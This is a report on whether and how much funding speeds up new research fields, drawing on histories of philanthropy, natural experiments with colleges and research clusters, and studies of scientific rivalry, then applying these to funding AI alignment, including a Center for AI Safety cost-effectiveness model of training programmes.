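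Funders achieved much less elsewhere in the conservative legal movement. Foundations spent millions on regional public-interest law firms. These relied on local businessmen, who tended to support government intervention when it helped their own businesses, despite their free-market principles. In 1980 Michael Horowitz described these faults in a report for one of the foundations, and by the 1990s many funders had moved their money to groups that avoided them. Two newer firms, founded in 1989 and 1991, soon had a record of important Supreme Court cases that none of the older firms had come close to matching. The cause and many of the donors were the same, which suggests that the design of an institution can matter as much as its budget.

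### Geriatrics

Geriatrics, the medical care of older people, had journals, textbooks and professional societies in the United States by the early 1980s, but few doctors for an ageing population. The John A. Hartford Foundation gave up other causes to concentrate on it. From 1982 to 2012 the foundation made 560 grants worth $451 million, according to its report *Celebrating Thirty Years of Aging and Health* (2012). Muehlhauser sees "little doubt" that the field would have grown much more slowly without this money, but he drew on only a few sources, and that report was one of the main ones.

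The John A. Hartford Foundation's best-known project started with $6.4 million for ten medical schools and grew into 28 Centers of Excellence. The foundation says that these centres trained 68% of American geriatrics fellows (doctors learning the specialty) and that 82% of the faculty they supported have stayed in academic geriatrics. *John A. Hartford Foundation Centers of Excellence Program*, a history of the centres, cites two evaluations which found that the programme increased the number of successful faculty with geriatric training. But the first ten schools had already shown expertise in geriatrics. Many of the fellows would presumably have trained there anyway, so the 68% mostly measures how well the foundation chose schools.

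The government had also started building the field of geriatrics before the John A. Hartford Foundation did. *The Landscape of Geriatric Fellow Scholarly Activity Participation* dates the growth of formal training to the National Institute on Aging, created in 1974, and to the research and training centres that the Veterans Administration began opening in 1976. One geriatrician quoted by Hartford says that it took foundations to "awaken the sleeping giant" of academic medicine, but Muehlhauser suggests that the Veterans Administration may have done more for the field than Hartford did.

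The number of geriatricians fell from 10,270 in 2000 to 8,502 in 2010, even while Hartford was still paying for centres (Lee and Sumaya 2013, *Geriatric Workforce Capacity*). By 2022 there were 7,413 (Becker's Physician Leadership, *Why physicians don't want to specialize in geriatrics*), although the population over 65 had grown by more than 60% in those two decades (KFF Health News, *Who Will Care for Older Adults?*). The geriatrician Jerry Gurwitz partly blames pay. The median geriatrician earns 9% less than a general internist, and training more professors does not close that gap.

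Without the John A. Hartford Foundation, the number of specialists might have fallen further, or from a lower peak. The foundation also wanted to change how other professions treat older people, and its record there looks better. It reports that more than 90% of undergraduate nursing programmes had added material on ageing by 2012, and the podcast GeriPal describes surgeons and oncologists taking up geriatric principles. The field's growth therefore looks quite different depending on whether one counts specialists or nursing courses. An alignment funder who hopes that AI companies will adopt safety methods has a similar choice between counting alignment researchers and measuring what the companies do.

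### Two fields that stayed small

Cryonics companies freeze people after death in the hope that future medicine can revive them. By Muehlhauser's figures, they have preserved only about 250 people since the 1960s. Molecular nanotechnology, a proposal for tiny machines that would build almost anything atom by atom, has attracted little scientific interest, although its advocates have promoted it since the mid-1980s. When the US government set up a large nanotechnology programme, it mostly left out Eric Drexler, who originated the idea, and funded more feasible work in chemistry and materials science.

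Both fields had philanthropists who kept them going, so a lack of patrons can't be the whole explanation. Muehlhauser suggests that their advocates made enemies by courting the general public before they had done much technical work, and by speaking dismissively of the sciences closest to their own. According to an advocate of cryonics, who may be biased, specialists in freezing living tissue retaliated by changing the rules of their professional societies to keep cryonicists out and threatening to boycott the only supplier of suitable storage vessels. A young field needs neighbouring fields for recruits and research money, so early investment that leads to a quarrel like this could delay the field instead of speeding it up.

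Muehlhauser also raises the simpler explanation that most scientists doubt either idea would work, and says he is very uncertain whether the advocates' behaviour made much difference. The contrast with bioethics is still suggestive. American doctors left medical ethics to outsiders, whereas chemists wanted nanotechnology for themselves and had a more practical version to offer when government money arrived.

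### The fields without histories

Historians rarely write about fields that never took off. If funders tried to build 100 fields with the same methods and 20 took off, historians might write about 18 of those and only two of the other 80. A reader of those 20 histories would conclude that the methods work 90% of the time, when the true rate is 20%. Even the true rate would overstate the effect of the funding if some of the 20 fields would have grown without it.

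Muehlhauser's method was open to this bias because he took some of his candidates from collections of successes and picked those with good sources. Including cryonics and nanotechnology helped, but they are unusual among failures because they were famous enough for people to write books about them. The other research listed in Open Philanthropy's *History of Philanthropy* also favours successes, with studies of how a health-care law passed, how drug prices fell and how lasting organisations began. A better study would take a foundation's complete list of grants for new fields in, say, 1975, and trace what happened to each one.

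Some fields also grow quickly without a large funder. Between 1965 and 1970, the share of Americans who named pollution among the problems that most needed government attention rose from 17% to 53%. Foundations gave early funding to virtually every environmental organisation that started in those years, yet as far as Muehlhauser could tell, they helped with very few of the roughly 12,000 local events on the first Earth Day. One of the movement's most useful legal tools, the environmental impact statement, came from a 1969 law that the major environmental groups did almost nothing to pass. A historian of any one of these organisations could easily credit its funder with growth that occurred across the whole movement.

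A movement can also wait decades for outside events to help it. The neoliberal movement, which campaigned for freer markets, traces its start to a meeting of 26 thinkers in 1938. It came to dominate economic policy in the United States and Britain only around 1980, after the inflation and stagnation of the 1970s had discredited its rivals. Muehlhauser credits its patient investment in academics, but thinks the biggest reason for its success may be that its policies suited big business, which paid to spread them. In his account, decades of preparation had made it a ready alternative when the crisis came. We can't tell from this history whether the preparation made the movement succeed sooner or only determined which movement succeeded.

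Histories are better at showing how an investment worked than how much it sped up a field. *History of Philanthropy Case Study* (Karnofsky, 2016) summarises research on the Center for Global Development, a think tank on policies that affect the world's poor. In 2001, a donor pledged it $25 million over five years. A similar institute had just closed, and another that opened in 2005 lasted only five years. People who knew the center thought the pledge had helped it survive, because good candidates would not leave the World Bank or a university for an employer that might run out of money in two years. Karnofsky also notes that interest in the subject was growing at the time, which would have helped any new institute. A funder can learn from this case that a long commitment attracts better staff. To estimate the speed-up, the funder would also need to know what those people would have achieved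 in their old jobs.

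## Natural experiments on new research institutions

When something like chance decides which places or groups receive a research institution, economists can estimate the institution's effect by comparing the recipients with those that narrowly missed out.

Most of their studies use a *difference-in-differences* comparison. Suppose two counties compete for a college, and each produces ten patents a year. Some decades later the winner produces 25 a year and the loser 18. The winner has gained 15 and the loser eight, so the estimated effect of the college is the difference, seven patents a year. Subtracting the loser's gain removes the effect of anything that raised patenting in both counties, such as a growing economy. Comparing gains instead of levels also allows for a winner that was always a little more inventive. The method assumes that patenting in the two counties would have grown in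 parallel without the college. Nobody can observe that, but economists can check whether it grew in parallel beforehand.

The method also assumes that the college has no effect on the losing county. If an inventor moves from the losing county to the winning one, the gap between them widens by two inventors, although the country has no more inventors than before. This is a problem for a funder who wants to speed up a whole field, even though a county that wants a college can ignore it.

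### Colleges and the towns that nearly got them

In the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, American towns competed for new colleges, and some of these contests were decided almost by chance. In 1882 North Dakota drew lots to decide where to put its two universities. Four years later a committee voted 23 times on where to put Georgia Tech before Atlanta beat Macon by one vote. Ezra Cornell kept Cornell University out of Syracuse because somebody there had cheated him of his wages when he was young.

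*How Do Institutions of Higher Education Affect Local Invention* (Andrews, 2023) compared the winning counties with the runners-up and found that a new college led to 62% more patents a year. The study used 63 runner-up sites and patent data from 1836 to 2010, according to the American Economic Association's summary, *Colleges and local economic growth* (2023).

Most of the extra patents came from outside the colleges. Andrews matched patents to old college yearbooks and found that only 12% of the patents in a college's county came from its alumni or faculty. It also made little difference whether a college specialised in technical subjects. Some of the losing counties got another state institution instead, such as a prison, an insane asylum or the state capital, and produced only slightly fewer patents than the counties with colleges.

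A prison doesn't train inventors, but like a college it brings people to a county. The population of college counties grew by about 65% relative to the runners-up, so patents per person hardly changed. In an earlier draft, *The Role of Universities in Local Invention* (Andrews, 2018), allowing for population removed about two-thirds of the estimated effect, and what remained could have been zero. People who had moved to the county produced almost 75% of its patents.

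Many of those people would presumably have invented something wherever they lived, so the country's gain from a college is probably much smaller than the county's 62%, though it is unlikely to be zero. In a still earlier draft, Andrews found that a college's benefits spread beyond its own county, and took this as a sign that colleges raised the total number of patents.

Local comparisons can also understate an institution's benefits when those benefits spread. In *Local Effects of Land Grant Colleges on Agricultural Innovation and Output*, Andrews found that colleges founded partly to improve farming led to more agricultural inventions nearby, but that farms in those counties did only slightly better than farms in the runner-up counties. The colleges may have done little for farming, or farmers in both sets of counties may have used the same inventions, in which case the comparison would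 miss most of the benefit.

The estimated effect on patents was 40% in the 2018 draft and 48% in another draft by Andrews, with only 5% of patents coming from alumni or faculty. The comparison with prisons and asylums gave much the same result each time, and it matters more here than the exact percentage.

### Wartime research contracts

Between 1940 and 1945, the US Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) signed more than 2,200 contracts with companies and universities, worth over $9 billion in today's money. The work included radar, mass-produced penicillin and early research on nuclear fission. *America, Jump-started* (Gross and Sampat, 2020) tracks later patenting in each "cluster", meaning one area of technology in one county. It compares clusters where OSRD had funded a large share of 1940s patents with clusters where it had funded a small share or none.

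Before the war, patenting in these clusters grew in parallel. It surged in the heavily funded ones during the war, fell back when the war ended, and then grew rapidly. By 1970 the most heavily funded clusters were producing 40% to 50% more patents a year than the unfunded ones, and the gap was still growing. In Middlesex County, Massachusetts, where MIT ran the main radar laboratory, communications patents rose nearly thirtyfold during the war and then returned to their prewar level. By 1965 they were at more than ten times that level. NBER's *World War II R&D Spending Catalyzed Post-War Innovation Hubs*, a summary of an earlier version of the study, reports that places with twice as many wartime patents had 60% to 65% more jobs in communications and electronics manufacturing in the 1970s.

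Many kinds of companies contributed to this takeoff by patenting more, including local ones that took up the new technology, distant ones that moved research into the area, and new ones. The wartime contractors and patents that cite wartime inventions account for little of it. Population growth doesn't explain it, because patents per person rose too. The effect was also about as large where the government funded little research after the war as where it funded a lot.

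The programme lasted only five years and appears to have caused crowding in on a huge scale, although some of those companies would have done their research somewhere else. Clusters with little wartime funding lost ground after the war, and Gross and Sampat suggest that invention may have moved from them to the heavily funded ones. They say that their method measures a widening gap between places, not a net gain. OSRD also didn't choose its contractors at random, since it wanted whoever could deliver good results fastest. The long-run effect came entirely from the 5% of counties that had patented most in the 1930s.

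Gross and Sampat also looked beyond individual counties and compared the United States with Britain and France. By 1970, American patenting had grown over 50% more than foreign patenting in the quarter of technologies that OSRD had funded most heavily. Research moving from one part of the United States to another can't explain that difference. Research moving between subjects might explain part of it, because one of their comparisons suggests that American inventors fell slightly behind foreign ones in technologies with little wartime funding. If inventors switched from chemistry to electronics, the nation's net gain would be smaller than the growth in electronics, but someone who only wants faster progress in electronics could count all of that growth.

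None of these figures measures a speed-up in years. The closest is MIT's 1946 claim, which Gross and Sampat quote, that its radar laboratory had advanced the field by 25 years in five. Taken literally, that is a 20-year lead. But MIT was describing its own laboratory, and it had to guess how fast radar would have developed in peacetime.

### Losing scientists and losing buildings

Funders of research capacity have to divide their money between people and facilities. Two disasters in German science give some idea of which matters more. The Nazi government dismissed many scientists, and Allied bombs later destroyed university buildings. Both the dismissals and the bombing hit some departments harder than others.

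Fabian Waldinger (2016) used these differences in *Bombs, brains, and science* to compare the two kinds of loss. Losing 10% of its scientists reduced a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations (a measure of how widely output varied), and output stayed lower in the long run. Losing 10% of its physical facilities reduced output by 0.05 standard deviations, and the department later recovered. The short-run effect of losing scientists was therefore about four times as large, and the gap grew over time.

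These results suggest spending money on researchers before offices, but they again measure effects on places. Many of the dismissed scientists emigrated and kept working, so a German department's loss was often an American or British one's gain. *Stimulating Collaborations* (Carayol, Henry and Lanoë, 2022) cites an earlier study by Waldinger which found that scientists in departments that lost colleagues did not publish less, or worse, than other scientists. If so, most of what a department lost was the work of the people who left. That would weaken the case for paying to bring researchers together to make each other more productive.

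Facilities probably matter more when researchers can't easily replace them. The Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition's *What Do Lab Disasters Tell Us about the Importance of Physical Capital* (2021) describes a study of fires, floods and explosions at research institutions. Scientists who lost specialised equipment published substantially less, and the drop persisted. Alignment theorists need little equipment, but computing power and model access may matter in the same way for researchers who experiment on large models, so paying for these may help them more than paying for office space.

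### Research centres in Europe

European governments have paid groups of researchers to work together on a theme, which is closer to what an alignment funder does. In 2010 and 2011, French research groups submitted 436 proposals for "laboratories of excellence" (LabEx), and the government funded 171 of them, with an average of €8.8 million each. Carayol and colleagues compared the members of winning and losing proposals that had similar grades from reviewers, within the range of grades that gave a proposal a 20% to 80% chance of winning.

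Members of the winning groups wrote 16% more papers with colleagues from their own cluster, and the increase reached 30% several years later. Their overall quality-adjusted output did not clearly change, although *Stimulating Peer Effects* (Carayol, Henry and Lanoë, 2020), an earlier version of the study, reported a modest gain in productivity. The later estimates are noisy and cover everyone in a participating research unit, including people who had little to do with the cluster, so a gain among the most active members could easily disappear in the average.

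The subject of the research did change. Scientists whose work the original proposal had not cited published 22% more papers on the cluster's theme. Cluster managers described shared seminars and jointly supervised PhD students, which may have drawn these scientists in. Many clusters also restricted internal grants to projects involving at least two of the founding laboratories, so some of the new partnerships may have existed mainly to qualify for the money. Carayol and colleagues think a cluster may be an efficient way to move scientists towards a promising topic, since ordinary grants do this only at great expense.

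Judging by these figures, LabEx did little to increase the total amount of French science, but it helped the themes it chose. A funder who cares only about alignment could consider that good enough.

Germany's Clusters of Excellence may have improved the quality of research more than its quantity. Hottenrott, Schaper and Schwierzy (2026), in *Clusters of Excellence and Science Spillovers to Industry*, studied three regions that received clusters related to 3D printing in 2006 and 2007, comparing them until 2013 with a weighted mix of other regions that already had large grants in the same area. The total number of papers on 3D printing did not rise significantly, but the number in the most-cited 10% of their field rose by about two-thirds, from roughly four a year to seven, and the number in the top 5% roughly doubled. Nearby companies did not patent more overall, but they produced more of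 the most-cited patents.

Papers on other subjects in the funded regions did not change, which makes it less likely that the clusters went to places that were improving anyway. The result for the top 10% also held in a stricter comparison with four regions whose bids reached the final round and lost, but the result for the top 5% was no longer statistically significant. With only three funded regions, one outstanding group could account for much of the difference. One purpose of the programme was to make Germany more attractive to top researchers. If a cluster recruited somebody who would have written the same papers in Zurich, the region's results would improve without any benefit to the field.

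Grants to whole universities seem to have had smaller effects. *Can Money Buy Scientific Leadership* (Carayol and Maublanc, 2024) compared French and German universities that won large "excellence" grants with similar universities across Europe. The grants raised output by 7% to 13%, depending on the measure, with the largest effects on international work and work with companies. The number of papers in the most-cited groups rose by a similar percentage, but the increase was not statistically significant. Over the same years, the winners barely kept their position against their European rivals, while French and German universities without grants fell behind. The grants had apparently prevented a decline, which the winners' ranking alone would not show.

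The gains from these programmes have not always lasted. *When Excellence is not Excellent* found that only some of the German universities with excellence funding improved their research significantly, and only for a few years. The evidence from the Nordic countries, which also have centres of excellence, is mostly descriptive. The *Bibliometric Report* (2015) by CWTS, a research centre at Leiden University, covers about 7,000 publications from Finnish centres between 2006 and 2013. Output rose slightly and citation impact fell slightly, but there was no comparison group, so these figures can't show whether the centres helped.

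There is some evidence that public research crowds in private R&D. IPP's *Does public research have a positive impact on firm R&D* reports that French companies spent more on research when they were close to a LabEx and worked in a related industry. In Germany, Krieger (2023) found in *Heterogeneous regional university funding and firm innovation* that one more Cluster of Excellence raised a local company's chance of innovating by 0.3 to 0.9 percentage points. The effect came from regions with many clusters, which Hottenrott and colleagues identify as Berlin and Munich. An alignment institute in Berkeley or London might likewise influence nearby AI developers, though perhaps it would make their models more capable as well as safer.

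### Arranged meetings

Researchers can start working together without a permanent centre. *A Field Experiment on Search Costs and the Formation of Scientific Collaborations*, by Boudreau, Brady and colleagues, tested how much a single meeting could encourage collaboration. About 400 researchers at Harvard and its hospitals who were interested in grants for new uses of medical imaging each had to attend one of three evening events before applying. The organisers assigned them at random to rooms of roughly 30 to 40 people, where they spent 90 minutes explaining their ideas to each other in front of posters.

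Pairs of researchers who had been in the same room were 75% more likely to apply for a grant together than pairs who had been in different rooms. The effect of that one evening was about a third as large as the effect of working in the same hospital. The researchers already shared an institution and a city and could look each other up in an online directory, but many potential partners had evidently not found each other.

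The effect was small in absolute terms: the chance that any given pair would apply together rose from 0.16% to 0.28%. Twelve rooms of 33 people contain about 6,500 pairs, so the meetings produced around eight extra partnerships. The estimate is also imprecise. Without the meetings, some of those people would probably have applied with somebody else, and the experiment counted applications a few weeks later but did not measure discoveries.

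Introductions may be worth less in a field where most people already know each other. The researchers at Harvard came from hospitals and departments that had little contact with each other, and in the French clusters, researchers from outside the cluster's theme changed most. This suggests that an alignment funder would gain more from a workshop that brings in cryptographers or neuroscientists than from another one for Berkeley researchers who already know each other.

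### From one place to a whole field

The same large increase in local output can speed up the field by very different amounts. Suppose an institute raises the amount of alignment research done in its city by 60%, about as much as a college raised patenting in its county, and that the city previously did a tenth of the field's work. If all of the extra research is new to the field, the field's output rises by 6%. In a field that grows 25% a year, a lasting increase of that size brings results forward by at most about three months. If two-thirds of the extra research moved there from alignment groups elsewhere, results come about a month earlier, and if all of it did, they come no earlier.

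Alignment's small size is an advantage here because it can recruit from the rest of machine learning, which is far larger, and each of those recruits adds to the field. The French clusters suggest that scientists can be drawn to a new topic by money and good colleagues. But the comparison ends a few years after the grants, so it can't show whether the same people would have taken up the topic later anyway.

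A lasting lead in one place is also weak evidence about whether the field as a whole would have caught up without the early investment. Middlesex County could stay ahead in electronics for decades even if its head start did not help Americans learn to make transistors any sooner. And when other places catch up by copying the leader's discoveries, the measured effect shrinks even though the field benefits.

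The wartime contracts and the German clusters both helped local companies most where research was concentrated, so a new alignment group that needs to hire quickly should probably open where others already exist. It is less clear that the field as a whole benefits, because these studies can't separate the benefits of concentration from the losses in the places that people left.

The delay may be the largest obstacle to applying the American result to alignment. OSRD began funding research in 1940, but the takeoff came only in the 1950s. If the deadline for alignment research is ten years away, a takeoff that slow would mostly come too late, and the funder would have to rely on what the institute's own researchers produced in its first few years.

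## Studies of whether other researchers would have done the work

When two teams independently reach the same result, the date the second team reached it shows roughly when the field would have had the result without the first team.

### Multiple discovery

For at least a century, people have collected examples of *multiple discovery*, in which two or more researchers independently make the same finding at about the same time. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 cases. They argued that discoveries are more or less inevitable, because researchers draw on the same knowledge and tools. Goforth, in *The theory of multiples*, cites four astronomers who each discovered sunspots in 1611. Telescope lenses had just become good enough, and Copernicus had made the sun's role an interesting question. The sociologist Robert Merton found more than 260 cases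 in 1961. According to (Roughly) Daily (2025), he also noted that people had been independently discovering multiple discovery itself since at least the early nineteenth century.

Merton's later article, *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, describes discoveries as "virtually inevitable" when the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators have turned their attention to the problem. A funder of a new field is usually paying for that attention. Merton's argument therefore gives little reason to think alignment results would have come soon anyway in years when hardly anyone was looking for them.

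In *How common is independent discovery?*, the economist Matt Clancy points out that such lists show only that multiple discovery is possible, because they omit everything that only one person discovered. Better estimates put the rate of multiple discovery at around 2% to 3% of academic projects. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2% said that somebody had beaten them to the result of their current project. If they were halfway through on average, the risk of being beaten over a whole project was about 2.5%. The rate for American patents seems to be far lower, since only about 0.02% of successful applications led to a ruling on who had invented something first.

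Clancy uses these rates to estimate how long an idea would wait for somebody else. If the chance that another researcher publishes it stays at 2% to 3% a year, there is a 54% to 67% chance that nobody does within 20 years. More people look for important ideas, so the chance for one of those might be 10% a year. The chance that nobody publishes it within 20 years would then be 12%, and the average wait would be ten years.

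The chance is unlikely to stay constant in a growing field. Suppose it starts at 2.5% and grows by 25% a year, in line with the number of researchers. Somebody else then has an even chance of finding the idea within about nine years, instead of 28. Growth again shortens the early lead, but nine years is still far longer than the leads of weeks or months in the earlier models, which assumed that any researcher's work could replace any other's.

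Wars have occasionally divided scientists into groups whose work can be compared. Clancy describes a study of the First World War, which cut scientists off from journals published on the other side. The topics of the two sides' papers drifted further apart each year until the war ended, so the two sides were not simply finding the same things. The Cold War separated mathematicians for much longer. Andrei Kolmogorov and his student Vladimir Arnold built up areas of Soviet mathematics in which Americans did much less work than their numbers would suggest. After the separation ended, Soviet work helped the American mathematician Persi Diaconis with a problem that had stumped him for 20 years. But nobody has checked how many of the best Soviet results Americans had also found, and Clancy suspects that the share would be higher than for ordinary results.

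### Scooped structural biologists

Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, measured the gap between rivals in structural biology, where researchers work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Journals require them to deposit each structure in the Protein Data Bank before publication, and the database keeps it secret until its release, usually two to six months later. If a second team deposits the same protein, or a very similar one, before that release, it must have finished without seeing the first team's structure. Hill and Stein found 1,611 of these races between 1999 and 2017, involving about 5% of all projects.

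In one race, a team at Leiden University collected its data in February 2012, seven months before a team at the University of California, Irvine. The Irvine team still deposited its structure first, in March 2013, a week before the Leiden team. Irvine's structure came out in June and Leiden's in August, so if the Irvine team had never started, the world would have had the structure two months later.

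In the races Hill and Stein studied, the losing team released its structure on average a little over four months after the winner. This is among the most direct measurements of a counterfactual speed-up, but the gap is short partly because they counted only rivals who had already finished, and the database releases every structure within a year of its deposit.

They also looked at teams that had collected their data but had not yet deposited a structure when a rival published. Those teams took 2.1 years on average to release theirs. That figure probably overstates how long the field would have waited without the winner, because the losing teams changed their plans. They added more proteins, wrote more about what the proteins do, and sometimes used the winner's structure to help solve their own. Teams normally deposit a structure one to two years after collecting the data, so most of the losing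 teams would probably have finished within about two years anyway.

Neither figure applies to a project without a rival. About 95% of projects had no rival near the finish, and another team might not have completed some of those for decades. The contested proteins were also more important on average. Papers on them received 26 citations in five years, compared with 17 for the rest. Stein (2021), in a thesis chapter written with Hill, found that the structures with the most potential drew more competition, and that teams finished them faster but did lower-quality work. Funding one more team in a crowded race may therefore also speed up its rivals and somewhat reduce the quality of the work.

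Structural biology is unusually easy to study because each protein has one right answer. Hill and Stein contrast this with economics, where many papers ask how minimum wages affect employment but use such different methods that the first doesn't really scoop the others. Alignment is probably more like economics. A second paper on detecting deception might replace only part of what the first offered. It can therefore be hard to agree, even afterwards, whether somebody else would have produced the same result, as with reinforcement learning from human feedback (training models on people's ratings of their answers).

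Researchers' own estimates of how soon others would have done their work may be unreliable. Hill and Stein asked 822 structural biologists how likely a competitor was to scoop them between submission and publication. The average answer was 27%, but the true rate was about 3%. If alignment researchers are similar, they will expect others to catch up sooner than they really would.

### After a star scientist dies

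In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) studied who takes up the work in a subfield after a leading researcher dies. They used the deaths of 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active. To define a subfield, they took a recent paper by the scientist and collected the articles most similar to it, using an algorithm that compares keywords, titles and abstracts. They then compared 3,076 of these subfields with about 31,000 others in which a similar leading scientist had survived.

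After a star researcher died, their former collaborators published 21% less in the subfield and everybody else published 9% more. The collaborators had accounted for only about a ninth of the articles, so total output rose by about 5%, though that increase could be due to chance. Among people who had never worked with the star, the number of papers in the most-cited 1% rose by 38%, while the number of little-cited papers hardly changed.

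Most of the newcomers came from other subfields. They worked on the central questions of the star's subfield but cited newer research and relied less on the star's papers. Azoulay and colleagues found little sign that the stars had deliberately kept them out, since only three of the 452 stars had recently sat on the panels that judge grant applications and another three had edited journals. They suggest that outsiders did not want to challenge a famous figure. More newcomers arrived after the deaths of the most accomplished stars. Fewer seem to have arrived where the subfield was close-knit or the star's collaborators had influence over funding, but most of those differences were uncertain.

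An early leader might therefore hold a field back. Suppose a funder builds the first alignment institute around one well-known researcher. If the institute's reputation discourages people with different ideas from entering the field, judging the institute by its papers will overstate what it adds. In an earlier version of the study, Azoulay and colleagues concluded that stars tend to stay in charge "a bit too long".

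In the more cautious published version, Azoulay and colleagues note that strong control may help a field at its start by letting people build on shared assumptions and methods. The stars were 61 years old on average when they died, so the study can't show what would have happened if they had never entered their subfields.

The subfields recovered, but the German university departments that lost scientists under the Nazis did not, probably because outsiders can take up a topic without joining a department. The newcomers did not publish more in total, so their work in the star's subfield displaced work on other topics. American medical schools alone employ more than 200,000 faculty members, so plenty of people could move into a vacant subfield from a closely related one. Newcomers might take longer to take up an alignment topic that lost its only research group.

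### The price of a change of direction

Nobody paid those newcomers to move. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) estimated how much a funder must pay to make scientists change direction, using targeted competitions at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Each competition set aside roughly $2 million to $3 million for a narrow topic, such as brain tumours in children. Myers measured how similar each competition's aims were to each scientist's earlier work. Azoulay and colleagues list an earlier version of the study among those that used the same algorithm as theirs, so "similar" means roughly that two texts share specialised keywords and other terms.

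Scientists who apply for a topic distant from their own work give up some of the advantage of their expertise, and presumably want more money in return. Myers used data on who applied for which competitions to estimate how much money makes up for a given distance, and found that similarity matters far more than money. *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), the American Economic Association's summary of the study, reports that the effect of being in the top 1% for similarity is about 100 times as large as that of being at the 80th percentile.

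Myers explains in *Scientist Led or Mission Oriented* that a scientist would want to expect about $4 million to change direction by 30%, a common amount. That is much more than any of the NIH's common grants provide. But the money pays for research, so the funder gets work on the new topic as well as a scientist who has moved to it.

Myers tested whether the grants changed what people did by comparing applicants with equally good proposals whose chances of winning differed because of unrelated limits on the NIH's budget. The winners published more than the losers and wrote papers closer to the competition's topic. Both effects faded after four to five years. A grant like this therefore resembles the temporary lift in the invented field, which saved weeks instead of months.

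Targeted grants may still be good value. Myers found that they seemed to attract more productive scientists, which may more than offset the extra cost of moving them.

The high price applies to people with established careers. Students should be cheaper to attract because they have less expertise to give up. Machine-learning researchers whose work is already close to alignment should be cheaper too. Myers knows of no grant meant simply to let scientists change the focus of their laboratories, and thinks some scientists may be stuck on poor topics as a result.

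Collaborators may make it easier to learn a new subject. *Balancing Specialization and Adaptation in a Transforming Scientific Landscape* (Gautheron, 2023) followed 2,094 high-energy physicists from 2000 to 2019, as interest shifted from particle colliders towards subjects such as dark matter. The physicists tended to move to areas where they could use what they already knew. Those whose collaborators had more varied expertise changed their research more, especially when the new area was far from the old one. These are only correlations, and the study left out physicists who quit the field, who may have changed the most.

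The first people to enter a new field have few such collaborators. *Building a new research field* (Clancy, 2022) discusses why starting one is hard. In the writer Venkatesh Rao's summary of the argument, bigger grants are too expensive, and it is difficult to persuade researchers that a topic matters without an acute crisis like Covid. Bioethics had such crises in the Tuskegee scandal and the arguments over heart transplants. Without a crisis, a funder may have to pay a lot to attract the first few researchers, but they could make the move easier for everyone who follows. That would be crowding in, and it is the best argument for paying so much early. None of these studies measured the size of this effect.

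### Busy topics and empty ones

Suppose an alignment institute produces ten results. Eight are on busy topics, where a rival is four months behind. The other two are on topics nobody else would have taken up for five years. The institute brings its results forward by 15 months on average, and the two neglected topics account for almost four-fifths of the time gained. A funder who looked only at the busy topics would put the average at four months.

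People may neglect a topic for good reasons, and the contested proteins turned out to matter more. But in this example, the neglected results would still provide half the total benefit if each were worth only about a quarter as much as a result on a busy topic.

The five-year estimate is much less certain than the four-month one. A constant 2.5% chance of rediscovery implies a wait of decades, but researchers took only a few years to move into the dead stars' subfields. An alignment topic nobody is working on could also fill quickly if a crisis made it look urgent, or if AI systems could take it up without the years of retraining a person needs. The lead from early funding would last only until the topic filled.

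A funder can often tell which topics many researchers already work on, and should expect to speed up progress on them by months at most. Choosing among neglected topics is harder. Clancy thinks the ideas most at risk of going undiscovered are those whose importance becomes clear only in retrospect, and a funder is no more likely than anyone else to recognise them in advance. This may be a reason to let some researchers choose unfashionable topics, instead of funding only problems that everyone already considers important.

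## Evaluations of alignment training and outreach programmes

Most alignment programmes try to recruit or train people, so their evaluations estimate how many researchers, or years of research, the field gained. Some evaluators model participants' careers, and others ask former participants what they are doing now. Almost all evaluators have to guess what participants would have done without the programme.

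### Quality-adjusted research years

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research and field-building organisation, published models of seven programmes, with benefits measured in QARYs. One QARY is a year of full-time research, done now, by an average machine learning research scientist at their most productive, on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness. Adversarial robustness research tries to make machine learning systems resist inputs designed to fool them.

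Other kinds of work get weights. A professor counts as ten scientists, and an engineer or a PhD student as a tenth of one. Someone twice as able counts double. Research on trojans (hidden behaviours that an attacker plants in a model) counts as ten times as relevant as adversarial robustness, and some other topics count for nothing. The value of a person's career is then

type × ability × total over 60 years of (research time × relevance × productivity × time discount × chance of still working in AI).

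The time discount makes research done a year from now worth 20% less than research done today. The modellers calculate the discounted value of the research with and without the programme, and the difference is the programme's benefit.

One of the seven programmes was a social event about safety at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. The model starts with about 300 attendees. If they were all scientists doing irrelevant research, and the event raised the relevance of their work from zero to 0.01 for the next 60 years, that would give 0.6 QARYs each, or about 180 in total. Many attendees were professors, which raises the total to 400. The model actually assumes a bigger shift in relevance, from about 0.21 to 0.26, which raises the total to 2,100. Allowing for changes in productivity, people leaving AI and the time discount brings it down to 150. The event cost $5,200, so it produced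 29,000 QARYs per $1 million.

| Programme | Cost | QARYs | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship, for high-school students | $9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 |
| Summer course for undergraduates | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| Student group at a top university | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| Undergraduate research stipends | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| Prize for detecting trojans | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
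| NeurIPS workshop | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| NeurIPS social | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |
| *For comparison:* one scientist for a year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| *For comparison:* one PhD student for five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |

In the model, the social is about 6,000 times as cost-effective as the Atlas Fellowship, almost entirely because it cost less per person. The model's figures imply that Atlas spent roughly $80,000 on each student, while the social spent about $17 on each attendee. The estimated benefits per person are nearly the same, at about 0.4 QARYs per student for Atlas, a ten-day residential programme with a scholarship, and about 0.5 per attendee for the social. The model counts anyone who stayed at the social for more than five minutes as an attendee.

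Atlas does badly partly because its students would not start research for years. Changes in productivity, people leaving AI and the time discount together cut its total from 3,100 QARYs to 43. The model also leaves out the programme's aims beyond technical safety research. Atlas's organisers were too busy to check the inputs, so the modellers tried to err on the side of optimism.

Topic weights matter just as much. The modellers considered a hypothetical version of the trojans prize on a subject ten times as relevant, with $15,000 less in awards. They estimated that it would produce 9,900 QARYs per $1 million, compared with 390 for the original. They warn that a programme's estimated benefit could differ a thousandfold between two plausible views about which topics matter.

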